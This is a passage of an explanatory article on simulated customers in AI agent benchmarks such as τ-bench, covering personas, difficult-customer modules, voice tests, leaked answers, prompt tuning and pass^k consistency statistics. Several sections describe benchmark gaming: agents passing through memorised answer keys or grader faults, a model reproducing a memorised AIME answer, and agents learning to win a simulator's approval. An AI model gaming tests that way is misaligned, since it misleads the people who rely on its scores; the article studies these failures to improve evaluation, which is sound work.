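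Agents tended to do better with the easy customer than with the hard one, as expected. Surprisingly, their scores without a persona were about the same as with the hard customer, or lower. Barres and colleagues conclude that developers should test with well-defined personas. But each task had only one persona, so the three groups contain different tasks, roughly 38 in each if the split was even, and some of the difference in scores may come from the tasks. Running every task with all three settings would have made the comparison cleaner.

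The phone must end up in the same state whichever persona is calling, so personas add variety here without changing the correct outcome. This would be harder in retail, where an impatient shopper might reasonably accept a worse exchange to end the call sooner.

Larger sets of personas produce larger differences. *A Three-Tier Persona Vector for Controllable User Simulation in Agentic Evaluation* (2026) describes customers by traits such as digital literacy, clarity and willingness to follow suggestions. Across about 49,000 sessions, the rate of achieved goals ranged from 51.2% for budget-conscious customers to 67.0% for the most capable and cooperative group. A company could therefore raise its agent's average by several points by testing it on easier customers, so a score means little unless the mix of personas is known.

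### Difficult customers

Most simulated customers are cooperative even when their persona is not. Shim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, built four kinds of trouble into the customer, drawing on marketing research and on logs of people talking to language models:

- **Unavailable services.** A model adds three requests that the agent's tools cannot fulfil, such as a window seat when the booking tool has no option for seats.
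- **Digressions.** The customer mixes in small talk based on a random persona, and complains if the agent ignores it.
- **Impatience.** The customer may lose its temper when the agent reports a failure, or when it has given all the necessary information and still has no solution. Each such event makes an outburst more likely, and after the first one the customer stays cynical.
- **Incomplete messages.** The customer writes fragments such as "Book train, 2" or sends a message that breaks off in the middle of a word.

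They tested five models on 157 τ-bench tasks, four times each. The figures are success rates in per cent.

| Agent | Cooperative | Unavailable services | Digressions | Impatience | Incomplete messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 45.5 | 41.7 | 39.5 | 45.1 | 45.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 41.4 | 36.8 | 32.3 | 37.6 | 39.3 |
| Qwen3-30B | 27.9 | 26.6 | 20.4 | 24.8 | 30.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 21.8 | 18.5 | 14.7 | 17.8 | 16.4 |
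| GPT-4.1-nano | 12.0 | 10.0 | 6.8 | 8.8 | 8.0 |

Digressions lowered agents' success rates the most. Averaged over these tasks and a set based on MultiWOZ, the rates were 29% lower than with cooperative customers, in relative terms. Combinations of behaviours had a larger effect than single behaviours. A customer who was both impatient and talkative reduced GPT-4.1-mini's τ-bench score to 33.8%, although impatience alone had hardly affected it.

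Some of the loss may come from the limit of 30 steps per conversation, because every model apologised far more to impatient customers and each apology used up a step. Shim and colleagues checked the limit and consider it sufficient. They also left out the eight τ-bench tasks in which the right answer is to transfer the customer to a human. Agents facing difficult customers transferred them too readily, and on these tasks that would have counted as success.

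Telling the model to be difficult worked less well than using separate modules to produce the difficult behaviours. In the MultiWOZ tasks, GPT-4.1-mini's success rate was 84.6% to 92.4% when the simulated customer had only a written description of two difficult behaviours, compared with 93.5% when the customer was cooperative. When modules produced the behaviours, its success rate was 76.1% to 86.0%, compared with 92.7% with a cooperative customer. Nine annotators also found the modular simulator more convincing, preferring it to the prompted one about 70% of the time, but matching recordings of real customers would be a harder test.

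The simulated customer's behavior also matters for training. Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, was trained only on conversations with cooperative customers. It then succeeded in 91.6% of MultiWOZ tasks with such customers, but in 61.2% when customers asked for unavailable services. Adding difficult customers to its training raised its success rate to 85.7% when customers asked for unavailable services and to 93.5% with cooperative customers.

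### Temperature

Yao and colleagues ran τ-bench's simulated customer at a temperature of 1.0, so it phrases the same request differently from run to run. But this randomness also makes any single result depend more on luck, and the customer occasionally gives an unlikely reply that is wrong.

The τ²-bench paper set the temperature to 0 for both the agent and the simulated customer to make their output more predictable. This makes failures easier to reproduce and investigate, but four runs of a task then reveal less about how the agent deals with different customers. The runs still weren't identical. If they had been, an agent's chance of succeeding in all four attempts would have equalled its chance in one, but it was lower, and in telecom it fell quickly as the number of attempts grew. Consistency figures from the two papers are hard to compare because the simulated customers in τ²-bench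 varied less from run to run.

### Checks on the customer's replies

Builders can also check the simulated customer's replies before the agent sees them. *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026), which tests coding agents that must talk to a simulated user, adds a step that revises each of the user's replies. Human reviewers found no fault with the user in 97.5% of dialogues with this step and 82.5% without it. Most of the improvement came from preventing the user from claiming abilities it lacked, such as running code.

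Shim and colleagues use two checks. A tracker splits the customer's goal into pieces and records which ones the customer has told the agent, and a verifier prevents the conversation from ending while the agent still has to act or is waiting for a confirmation. With these checks, even customers showing two difficult behaviours conveyed every piece in at least 93.8% of first attempts on τ-bench. The researchers reran the remaining conversations until no pieces were missing.

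If the simulated customer tries to leave before it has mentioned everything, the program makes it deliver the rest, so an agent that forgot to ask a necessary question may still receive the answer. The tracker's check ensures that the task is solvable, but it weakens the test of whether the agent can find out what it needs to know.

A simpler remedy is to use a better model for the customer, though price is a poor guide to quality. In Jain and Sandhu's comparison, Sonnet 4.6 followed all its instructions 78% of the time and cost about 18 cents per conversation, while Gemma-31B did so 85% of the time for less than 2 cents. GPT-5.5's average score as the agent also varied by 15 points depending on which model played the customer.

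The best choice also depends on the language. *J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026) translated and adapted τ-bench for Japan, compared several models as customers, and chose GLM-5.2 because it distorted the results least. When GLM-5.2 played both customer and agent, 63 of 342 retail conversations still failed, and a judging model attributed 36 of those failures to the customer and 23 to the agent. Yano and colleagues think the simulator follows its guidelines less faithfully in Japanese than in English.

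### Text or voice

In a text conversation, a simulated customer waits for its turn and spells names correctly. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) instead turns 278 retail, airline and telecom tasks into phone calls in which both sides can speak at once. A language model writes the caller's words, a speech synthesiser reads them aloud, and a program adds background noise and phone-line distortion. The simulation advances in steps of 200 milliseconds of audio and can pause between them, so even a slow model can play the caller.

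Under "clean" conditions, the caller has an American accent, the line has no background noise, and the caller never interrupts the agent. Under "realistic" conditions, the caller has one of five other voices, including an elderly American woman and speakers with Bengali, Sichuanese, French and Maharashtrian accents. Street or television noise plays throughout, with a car horn, a barking dog or a similar sound about once a minute. The audio briefly drops out at times, and the caller sometimes coughs or speaks to someone else in the room. Every two seconds, a model determines whether the caller should interrupt the agent or murmur "mm-hmm". A fixed random seed sets the timing of the noise and dropouts, so different agents face the same disturbances even though the caller's words vary.

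Mei Patel, the customer with the jigsaw puzzle and the mistyped address, also appears in this version. The agent talks over Patel's opening sentence after eight seconds. Later it asks which problem to deal with first, and Patel cuts in with "Jigsaw first". The agent then says nothing for five seconds. When Patel tells someone else to wait a moment, the agent stops talking and replies, "Sure, take your time."

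The table gives success rates in per cent for three voice systems released between December 2025 and February 2026. The columns for noise, accents and turn-taking show results when these difficulties are added one at a time to the clean retail calls. Turn-taking covers interruptions, murmurs, coughs and remarks to other people.

| System | All tasks, clean | All tasks, realistic | Retail, clean | With noise | With accents | With turn-taking | Retail, realistic |
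|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 51 | 38 | 48 | 46 | 30 | 52 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | 71 | 67 | 60 | 57 | 45 |
| Google | 31 | 26 | 45 | 40 | 44 | 33 | 30 |

GPT-5 solved 85% of the same tasks in text, so most of the gap between text and voice was already present with clean audio. Accents lowered the score of xAI's system by 18 points and Google's by only one, a difference that a text benchmark cannot measure. With 114 retail tasks, changes of about four points, such as xAI's small gain from turn-taking, may be due to chance.

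Voice also gives the simulated customer more ways to go wrong. Two reviewers examined 91 failed calls and traced 14 of the failures to the simulated caller. The agent was at fault in the rest, often because it misheard a name or email address, even when the caller spelled it out, and so could not verify the customer's identity. Matching exact strings doesn't work for spoken amounts, so a language model judges whether the agent gave the required information instead.

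Sierra's *τ-voice* reports that the best score for a voice system rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026, when xAI released a voice model that reasons before it speaks. *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders* cites a run by Artificial Analysis in which the same model scored 52.1%. The 15-point gap suggests that the two set-ups differed in some important way.

The simulated caller is still easier to deal with than many real ones. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that it is more patient than a person and has a perfect memory. It also reads a transcript of the agent's words, so it never mishears them. Its accents are synthesised, so the accent results are indicative at best. Sierra keeps the official test voices private, so developers cannot tune an agent to them, but it offers a script that generates similar voices for practice.

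## Why a customer who responds is harder to exploit than a fixed script

A developer who knows a test's customer lines in advance can build an agent around them. This is much harder with a simulated customer, because its lines depend on what the agent says. The argument rests on four claims: the agent must ask for information to get it, its mistakes change what the customer says next, stored replies stop fitting once a conversation varies, and a script can give away the answer. Each claim is true to some extent, but none of these effects makes a test harder to game once its answers have leaked.

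### The same customer, scripted and live

In the example Yao and colleagues use to introduce τ-bench, Mia Li has a basic economy ticket to Los Angeles and wants to fly to San Francisco on the same day instead. Li has a hidden instruction to have the agent cancel the flight and book a new one if the airline can't change it. The policy forbids changes to basic economy tickets and allows customers to cancel them only within 24 hours of booking.

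The agent looks up the reservation and finds a basic economy ticket that Li booked at 6 p.m. on 14 May. It is now 3 p.m. on 15 May, so Li has three hours left to cancel. The agent explains that it can't change the ticket but can cancel it and book another, and asks whether Li wants that. Li replies, "Oh… In that case just cancel it", and the agent cancels the reservation.

Suppose someone turns this conversation into a fixed script. The customer always asks to change the flight and then says "In that case just cancel it". The second line makes sense only if the agent has offered to cancel, but the customer says it regardless.

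A fixed script helps agents that handle the first message badly. One agent might overlook the 24-hour rule and say only that it can't change the ticket. Another might reply "Let me look into that" and do nothing. Both then receive the next scripted line, which contains the solution and the customer's consent to it. The task is supposed to test whether an agent can find a permitted alternative, but an agent can pass this part by doing what the customer says.

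The script can also cause problems for a careful agent. If the agent first asks Li to confirm the reservation number, the reply is still "In that case just cancel it". An agent that takes this at face value might cancel before checking whether the policy allows it, and one that repeats its question gets no reply because the script has no more lines.

A simulated customer who responds avoids both problems, but this example is easier to game than it looks because Li's hidden instruction already contains the fallback. If the agent says only that it can't change the ticket, Li may well ask it to cancel and rebook, which helps the agent as much as the scripted line would. The agent at least has to refuse the change first, and it must still check the 24-hour limit itself because Li can't see the policy.

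If the author removed the fallback from the instruction, only the agent could suggest it, but the simulated Li might accept the offer in one run and decline it in the next. The task would then no longer have a single right outcome. τ-bench's grading depends on authors writing such preferences into the instruction, and a talkative customer can then reveal them to the agent.

### Asking for information

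When Li booked a flight to Seattle in the conversation described earlier, the agent's searches returned six flights. An agent that picked one at random, without learning when Li could leave or how much the price mattered, would have had a one-in-six chance of being right. It would also have had to guess how Li wanted to pay.

An agent could get all the facts from a fixed script by answering every message with "Please go on" until the script ended, then acting on everything at once. This shouldn't work on a simulated customer instructed to wait for questions.

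An agent that only says "Please go on" may have some success in practice, because simulated customers often volunteer details too early. Running such an agent would be an easy way to measure how much a simulator gives away.

### Reacting to mistakes

A customer who reacts to mistakes doesn't always make the test stricter. When Li rejected the early flights to Seattle, the agent learned of a time limit it had failed to ask about. A scripted customer might have accepted one of the flights or changed the subject. Li's objection let the agent recover from a careless start, but this isn't a flaw in the simulation, because real customers object too.

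An agent's mistake also has no effect on the conversation if the simulated customer doesn't notice it, and a customer who agrees with everything is close to a fixed script. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026), which proposes a way to train agents with more realistic simulated users, lists agreement with the agent's errors among the known faults of uncalibrated simulators.

### Stored replies that no longer fit

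A stored reply may not answer a new system's question, as with the tourist looking for Indian food. Cheng and colleagues note that the muddled history can also worsen the system's later replies. *SimulatorArena* (2025) adds that tests on human-written histories, which grade one response at a time, failed to capture how well a system handles a whole conversation.

These complaints are mainly about accuracy, but the mismatch also lets developers game the benchmark. If a developer tunes an agent to ask its questions in the same order as the recorded clerk, every stored reply fits. The agent's score goes up even though it hasn't become any better with customers who say something else.

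Adding more branches to the script wouldn't solve this. Li's agent could have asked its five booking questions in 541 ways, counting every way of grouping them into messages and ordering the messages, and nobody would write replies for all of them.

But a simulator doesn't need a language model to cope with this. The agenda-based simulators of 2007 could answer questions in any order because they worked from a goal rather than a list of lines. A simulator is harder to exploit when its replies depend on the agent's messages. Language models extend this protection to requests that are hard to represent as an agenda and to messages written in everyday language.

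### What happens without a customer

In the τ²-bench paper, Barres and colleagues ran the telecom tasks in three versions, which seems at first to test the value of a live customer directly.

| Version | What the agent receives | Who operates the phone |
|---|---|---|
| Default | The customer's messages | The customer |
| No-user | A ticket with the problem and the criteria for success | The agent |
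| Oracle plan | The tool calls that solve the task, plus the customer's messages | The customer |

In the default version, GPT-4.1 solved 34% of tasks and o4-mini solved 42%. Without a customer, they solved about 52% and 67%, gains of 18 and 25 points. The gap was 30 to 40 points on tasks that needed few actions and fell below 20 points as the number of actions rose. It narrowed partly because scores with a customer were already close to zero on tasks that needed more than seven actions, so they had little room to fall.

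Working through a customer made the tasks much harder for these two models, but the results don't show exactly why, because several things changed at once. The agent without a customer didn't have to ask what was wrong, explain steps or wait for someone to carry them out. Its ticket also included the criteria for success.

Mistakes by the simulated customer also explain some of the difference. In the audit described earlier, which also used GPT-4.1 as the agent, 6% of telecom conversations contained a customer error that made the task impossible. If that rate held here, such errors could account for at most about six of GPT-4.1's 18 points.

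The experiment doesn't directly prove that a live customer makes a test harder to game. It compares a live customer with no customer, whereas the argument compares one with a script, and nobody tried to exploit either version. A test can also become more difficult without becoming harder to game. If the phone failed at random in a fifth of conversations, scores would fall, but an agent could exploit a weak grader as easily as before.

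The oracle-plan version is better evidence about gaming, although Barres and colleagues designed it for another purpose. It gives the model a list of the tool calls that solve the task, which is essentially a leaked answer key. Both models did better with the list, and o4-mini gained more. The live customer therefore didn't cancel out the advantage of knowing the answer.

Many telecom repairs happen on the customer's phone, so even an agent with the full solution must still persuade the customer to carry it out, one step at a time. In retail and airline tasks, an agent with the solution can make every change itself.

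### The missing comparison

A direct test would use one set of tasks in two versions, one with fixed customer lines and one with a customer who responds. Researchers would optimise one agent against each version, by training it or repeatedly revising its prompt. They would then try both agents on real people, or at least on a simulator neither had encountered. If the argument is right, the agent tuned to the script should lose more of its score.

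No published study appears to have compared a system trained against a live simulator with one trained on fixed lines. The closest in subject is *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, which warns that an agent in training can learn to win the simulator's approval instead of completing the task. Cheng and colleagues optimised a system against a live simulator, and its success rate rose while its writing got worse, but they did not train a second system on fixed lines.

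The case for a customer who responds therefore rests on reasoning about examples such as Li's, and on older evidence that tests using stored lines can give inaccurate results. This is good reason to think that a responsive customer makes it harder for an agent to succeed by memorising the customer's lines. It is unknown how much harder gaming becomes overall, because an agent can also learn to exploit the simulator's habits.

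### Leaked answers

Only the wording varies between runs of a τ-bench task. The hidden instruction and the correct database changes are the same every time.

Suppose an agent has seen the answer key for Li's flight change. Li's name and opening request should be enough for it to recognise the task. It can then cancel the old reservation and book the new flight without asking a question or waiting for consent, and the database will end up in the state the grader checks for. The agent would also succeed on every repeat of the task, so a leak can look like excellent consistency.

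The best-documented leak came from the benchmark's own code and led *TAU-bench Airline* to withdraw an agent's results. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested several models on the airline tasks using the official τ-bench repository's "few-shot" agent, whose prompt included worked examples. After the team had spent about $1,000 on these runs, an automated search of the conversation logs revealed that the examples included tasks from the test itself.

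Nobody had meant to cheat, and the simulated customer had worked normally throughout. Kapoor and colleagues believe they would have missed the leak if they had looked only at the scores.

Leaks of test material into a model's training data are harder to find. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 describes several filters against them. One removes documents that contain at least five exact question-and-answer pairs from a test. Another removes a document if more than 40% of its 20-token sequences also occur in a test (tokens are words or parts of words). A third looks for "canary strings", distinctive markers that some benchmarks include so that developers can exclude those benchmarks from training data.

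The filters still missed reworded questions from AIME, a mathematics competition. In one printed solution, the model arrived at the fraction 27,903/32,768 and had to add its numerator and denominator. The sum is 60,671, but the model wrote 237, the correct answer to the original question. It had apparently reproduced a memorized answer after making a mistake in its working.

Such filters may work even less well for simulated conversations. A transcript of a τ-bench run can contain all the right tool calls, including the correct item numbers, but share little wording with the published task because the simulated customer rephrases the instruction. This variation makes a live test harder to memorise line by line, but it could also make leaked copies harder to recognise.

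Publishing complete recordings of benchmark conversations lets outsiders check a score, but successful recordings are also worked solutions that anyone can train on. Sierra's *τ-Bench leaderboard*, a post introducing the company's public rankings, describes entries that link to such recordings. The Princeton leaderboard encrypts its logs and publishes instructions for decrypting them, so researchers can still read them but automated collection doesn't pick up the plain text.

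The recordings can also help expose leaked answers. If an agent makes the right change before the customer asks for it, or uses an item number it never looked up, it has probably seen the answer.

### New and private tasks

Writing new tasks is the obvious remedy. *τ^τ-Bench* changes the brands and replaces every policy value in the airline and retail domains, then adjusts the database and tasks to match. This is meant to keep the coding agent, which has to work out the policy from a company's records, from recalling the public rules instead.

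The telecom and banking values were left unchanged because far less memorisation of those domains had been observed. This suggests that models had memorised at least some of the older policies. That matters less than a leaked answer key would, because an ordinary τ-bench agent is given the policy anyway.

*τ^τ-Bench* also hides the evaluation tasks from the coding agent and keeps a second set of 53 tasks private. A private set prevents developers from looking up the answers, but it also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes. Anthropic was able to find errors in the airline tasks of τ²-bench and submit corrections because those tasks were public. Sharing some tasks and withholding others of the same kind is a reasonable compromise. A large difference between a model's scores on the two sets would then be a warning sign of gaming.

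Generated tasks are easier to replace. The telecom generator's 2,285 tasks could fill twenty separate tests of 114 tasks each. An agent that had memorised the answers to one test would not have memorised the answers to the next.

But every new test would combine the same small faults, each with the same repair. An agent that knew the repairs could solve combinations it had never seen. Up to a point this is competence, since a human technician learns the same list. It becomes gaming if the agent does well only on this mock phone and this mock company, which has four customers, nine phone lines and five plans. Changing the combinations wouldn't reveal such gaming, so testers would also need new faults and new records.

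Another option is to separate practice tasks from test tasks. τ²-bench's retail domain is officially split into 74 training tasks and 40 test tasks. *DAEDALUS* (2026), a method in which an agent practises on tasks it generates itself, uses this split. According to the paper, five competing methods learned from the training tasks and so had information that its own method did not.

The split prevents an agent from repeating answers, but both groups of tasks use the same shop, with the same products, policy and tools. An agent that makes up its own practice tasks can also learn how the shop works, even if the test tasks are private. Scores on the smaller test set are also less precise. At a success rate near 50%, the standard error is about eight percentage points on 40 tasks and about five on the full set.

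Researchers also need to keep track of which task set they are using. The submission instructions in *tau2 bench*, a copy of the benchmark's documentation, are for entrants to run the complete standard set so that results remain comparable with the original paper. An agent that had already learned from the 74 training tasks would have practised on about 65% of the retail test.

### Changing the prompts

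Whoever runs the test controls the prompts of both the agent and the simulated customer. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 discloses that the company changed both when it tested the model on τ²-bench. Anthropic added text to the agent's prompt to address weaknesses that had appeared with the standard prompt. For telecom tasks, it also added text to the customer's prompt, because the customer sometimes ended conversations incorrectly. An older model, Claude Opus 4.1, played the customer.

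The change to the telecom customer looks like a legitimate fix. Barres and colleagues had found the same kind of error in their audit, where customers announced a transfer to a human before the agent had made one. Correcting it removes failures the agent didn't cause, but it also means the agent faced a different customer from the one in the original paper.

The addition to the agent's prompt is harder to judge. A company that deploys an agent will write instructions to prevent its usual mistakes, so testing a model with such instructions is realistic. But if developers find those mistakes by studying failures on the test tasks and then report a score on the same tasks, they have partly fitted the prompt to the test. A customer who responds offers little protection against this, because the same types of mistake recur in every run, whatever the customer's wording.

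Anthropic's results give some idea of how much the changes could matter.

| Model | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.9% | 98.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 98.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 86.8% | 71.5% |

All three models received the added text, so it can't explain the 27-point difference in telecom between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5. Comparisons among these models are therefore fairly safe, but comparisons with other companies' models are less so. For example, the system card's summary lists Gemini 3 Pro at 98.0% on telecom without identifying the customer model or prompts used.

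The system card also gives two scores for Opus 4.5 on the original airline tasks, 67.9% in a footnote and 70.1% in a table, without explaining the difference. The difference is small but larger than many of the gaps between leading models.

Anthropic would need to report scores with and without the added text to measure its effect. Even a remark such as OpenAI's "no prompt tuning" covers only one of the choices that affect the score. Another is which model plays the customer.

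Sierra acknowledges that companies rarely publish the prompts and settings behind their scores. Its leaderboard collects these details and marks an entry as verified if it includes the full conversations and an independent check confirms the results. Readers can then see how an agent got its score, but an entrant could still have tuned the prompt to the test.

The rules in *tau2 bench* require each entrant to use one agent model and one customer model, with identical settings, in all three domains. Entrants must also run every task and may submit only one result per domain. They therefore can't choose a helpful customer model for retail and a different one for telecom, or leave out difficult tasks. But two entries may still use different customer models.

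Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line tasks, has a stricter rule. Its *Leaderboard integrity update* defines cheating as altering the benchmark in a way that gives an agent an advantage, or giving the agent information about specific tasks. One entrant had changed the time limits, said it hadn't known this was cheating, and submitted new results shortly afterwards.

This definition would clearly rule out a τ²-bench agent prompt that contained answers to test tasks. It is less clear whether it would rule out an agent prompt that warns against common mistakes, or a customer prompt that stops conversations from ending prematurely. The benchmark's maintainers could resolve the customer prompt case simply by adding the fix to the standard prompt and running all entries with that prompt and the same customer model.

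## Repeated trials and the measurement of consistency

Benchmark scores usually cover a single attempt at each task. A deployed agent handles the same kind of request hundreds of times, and it may correct one customer's address but fail to correct the next customer's. Yao and colleagues therefore proposed pass^k ("pass hat k"), the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. The older metric, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

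pass@k makes sense for programming, because a developer can test ten versions of a program and keep one that works. An airline can't book a customer ten times and keep the correct booking.

### Estimating both from the same runs

Suppose a tester runs a task n times and the agent succeeds c times. With C(a, b) as the number of ways to choose b items from a, the estimates for that task are:

**pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)**

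**pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)**

For each task, the tester estimates pass^k as the fraction of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes, and pass@k as the fraction that contain at least one success. The tester then averages each estimate over all the tasks.

If an agent succeeds in 6 of 8 runs, 15 of the 28 possible pairs of runs contain two successes and one contains two failures. Of the 70 possible groups of four runs, 15 contain only successes and none contains only failures, because the agent failed just twice.

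| k | pass^k | pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6/8 = 0.75 | 6/8 = 0.75 |
| 2 | 15/28 = 0.54 | 27/28 = 0.96 |
| 4 | 15/70 = 0.21 | 70/70 = 1.00 |

Both formulas are unbiased, meaning that their estimates would average to the true value over many repetitions of the whole experiment. Raising the observed success rate to the power k gives an estimate that is too high on average, because a lucky success rate raises the result by more than an equally unlucky one lowers it. In this example, it gives 0.75⁴ = 0.32 instead of 0.21.

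The unbiased estimate is very coarse for a single task when k is close to n. *AgentWorld* (2026), a framework for testing agents, describes an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 runs and gives its pass^8 as 2.2%, which it interprets as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. But an agent with a true success rate of 80% would have a 16.8% chance of succeeding eight times in a row. With seven successes in the 10 runs, the estimate would have been 0, and with nine it would have been 20%. The estimate is informative only when averaged over many tasks.

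### Equal averages, different agents

In τ-bench's original 2024 results, GPT-4o solved about 61% of retail tasks on a single attempt but fewer than 25% on all eight attempts (pass^8). If its chance of success had been 61% on every task, its pass^8 would have been only about 2%. GPT-4o must therefore have solved some tasks nearly every time and others rarely.

This difference matters to a company even when the average stays the same. One agent might always solve the same 60% of tasks, while another has a 60% chance on every task. Both fail 40% of customers on average, but their pass^8 scores are 60% and 1.7%. The company can find out which requests the consistent agent can't handle and send those to its staff, but it can't do this with the erratic agent, which might fail on any request.

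*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) measured consistency on a larger scale with Thinkingbox, a Microsoft test environment. Its benchmark has 507 tasks set in five invented organisations: an online shop, a hotel company, a car insurer, and the internal support desks of a bank and a consultancy. The team based the tasks on confidential business cases but made up all the records. They ran each of the 18 models 20 times on every task, which gave 10,140 conversations per model.

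Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a traveller who wants a quiet room, away from elevators and ice machines. An agent might look up the booking and say it added the request, but leave the booking's special-requests field empty. To pass, the agent must put the preference on the booking and close the support ticket with the correct resolution. As in τ-bench, a program compares the final records with the expected ones. A language model also checks that the agent told the traveller the request was subject to availability, but only 30 of the 507 tasks include such a check.

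Every run starts from a fresh copy of the records, so one attempt can't affect the next. GPT-5.4-mini plays the customer. Its first message is the same in every run, and it should reveal further facts only when the agent asks. The agent ends the conversation, so the customer can't hang up too early.

| Agent | One attempt | All 20, as reported | Tasks passed in all 20 runs | Tasks never passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
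| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 47.53% | 241 (47.5%) | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 30.62% | 128 (25.2%) | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 46.89% | 231 (45.6%) | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 17.60% | 68 (13.4%) | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.70% | 10.93% | 38 (7.5%) | 54 |

The reported figures differ from the strict counts because Li and colleagues used the shortcut of raising each task's success rate to the power 20. With 20 runs, the unbiased formula gives the strict count, which scores any task the agent failed even once as zero and so makes weak models hard to tell apart. Under the shortcut, a task with 19 successes still counts as 0.36. But the figure for Claude Opus 5 is exactly 241 divided by 507, so Li and colleagues seem to have used the strict count for that model alone, which makes its lead look smaller than it was. By the strict count, Kimi-K3 fell from 57.37% to 13.4%, rather than to the reported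 17.60%.

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 score one point apart on single attempts, but the number of tasks Astra passed in every run is more than three times Kimi-K3's. Astra also failed 147 tasks in every run, while Kimi-K3 failed 31. Kimi-K3 solved almost every task in the benchmark at least once, but a company couldn't rely on it to solve them each time.

An audit of 15,000 Thinkingbox conversations found that 5,843 contained no customer messages after the fixed opening message. In those conversations, any variation between runs came from the agent.

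### Lucky runs and dependable exploits

An unchanged agent gets a different score each time it is tested. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran twelve set-ups ten times each on 500 coding tasks, which involve no simulated customer. The gap between each set-up's best and worst runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points.

Setting the temperature to 0 didn't remove the variation. In one pair of runs at that setting, a model produced the same first 93 tokens, then wrote "Let me search" in one and "Let me check" in the other. In the first run, it then searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while in the second it searched a whole directory and solved the task.

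A developer can gain a few points by running a benchmark ten times and publishing the best result. The gain is larger on a small benchmark. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of passing each of 25 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks and always gets the same result on the other 25. Its score has a standard deviation of five percentage points from run to run, and the best of ten runs will average nearly eight points above the agent's mean score.

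Under pass^8, one lucky run can't make up for failures in the other seven, because all eight must succeed. But a developer could still run several batches of eight and publish the best one, so repeated trials prevent selective reporting only if every run counts toward the published score.

Repeated trials do not protect against an exploit that works every time. An agent that has memorised an answer key keeps the same score at any k, and a program that ends every conversation without acting passes the same tasks in every trial.

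Raising k increases the share of the score that comes from such exploits. Suppose an agent always passes 10% of tasks through a fault in the grader and has a 50% chance of legitimately passing each of the others. Its single-attempt score is 55%, and less than a fifth of that comes from the exploit. Its pass^8 is 10.4%, and nearly all of that comes from the exploit.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures consistency separately from ability. Outcome consistency is the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's success rate on a task. For each task, this value is 1 if the agent always passes or always fails, and 0 if it passes half the time. In Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which uses this measure, an agent with 32.1% accuracy has an outcome consistency of 0.69, while one with 78.5% accuracy has 0.50. The measure helps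 find erratic agents, but an agent that exploits the grader every time would get a perfect score.

### The cap from simulator errors

If the simulated customer sometimes makes a task impossible, even a perfect agent can't reach 100%. Let e be the chance of such an error in each conversation. If errors are independent and equally likely in every task, a perfect agent's pass^k is (1 − e)^k.

| Error rate | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 8 | k = 20 |
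|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| 6% | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| 12% | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.08 |

These rates roughly match the rates of critical errors that human reviewers counted in the banking, telecom and retail domains. An error rate that lowers a perfect agent's score by six points on one attempt lowers it by 39 points at k = 8.

The cap is higher if errors cluster in certain tasks. In the extreme case, the customer ruins the same 6% of tasks every time and no others, so a perfect agent scores 0.94 at any k. If the customer instead ruins 12% of conversations in half the tasks and none in the rest, the average is still 6%, but the cap on pass^8 is 0.68. The table shows the lowest possible cap for each average error rate.

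The simulated customers' errors are likely to cluster somewhat by task, since complicated conditional instructions contain more conditions to miss. To measure this, reviewers would have to check several runs of the same task and report the errors for each task. The audit by Barres and colleagues gives only totals for each domain.

High scores are also evidence that the simulated customers' error rate is limited. A telecom score of 99.1% is impossible if 6% of conversations can't succeed. Either the simulated customers in recent tests are more reliable than the one reviewers audited in 2025, or some of the errors the reviewers called critical didn't make success impossible. Likewise, Claude Opus 5 passed 47.5% of Thinkingbox's tasks 20 times in a row, but it could have passed at most 29% if such errors affected 6% of conversations and were spread evenly across tasks.

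The Thinkingbox audit looked for customer messages that made important claims without support or contradicted earlier information. Two language models flagged at least one such message in 9.77% of the conversations in which the customer sent more than an opening message. Two people checked 60 of the flagged messages and confirmed about half. A flagged message didn't necessarily make the task impossible.

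The share of flagged customer messages varied with the agent, from 0.39% with Qwen3.6-27B to 23.88% with GPT-5.2, although the same model played the customer. Human reviewers didn't validate the rates for individual agents. But if the differences are real, some agents prompt the customer to invent things more often than others, and no single cap applies to them all.

### Small sets of tasks

More runs reduce only part of the uncertainty in a score. The rest comes from the choice of tasks, since another 50 airline tasks might have been easier or harder. Li and colleagues combine the two parts in one formula:

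**variance of the score = (variance between tasks + average variance within a task / runs per task) / number of tasks**

Suppose an agent's success rates on 50 tasks are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. The standard error of its score is then 7.1 points with one run per task and 4.3 points with 20. More runs cannot bring it below 4.1 points, because repeating the tasks shows how the agent does on those 50 but not how it would do on others.

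Princeton's cleaned-up version of the airline domain keeps 26 of the 50 tasks and drops those with faulty answer keys or unclear instructions. Each remaining task accounts for 3.8 percentage points. The two most accurate agents scored 83.1% and 80.8%, a difference of less than one task.

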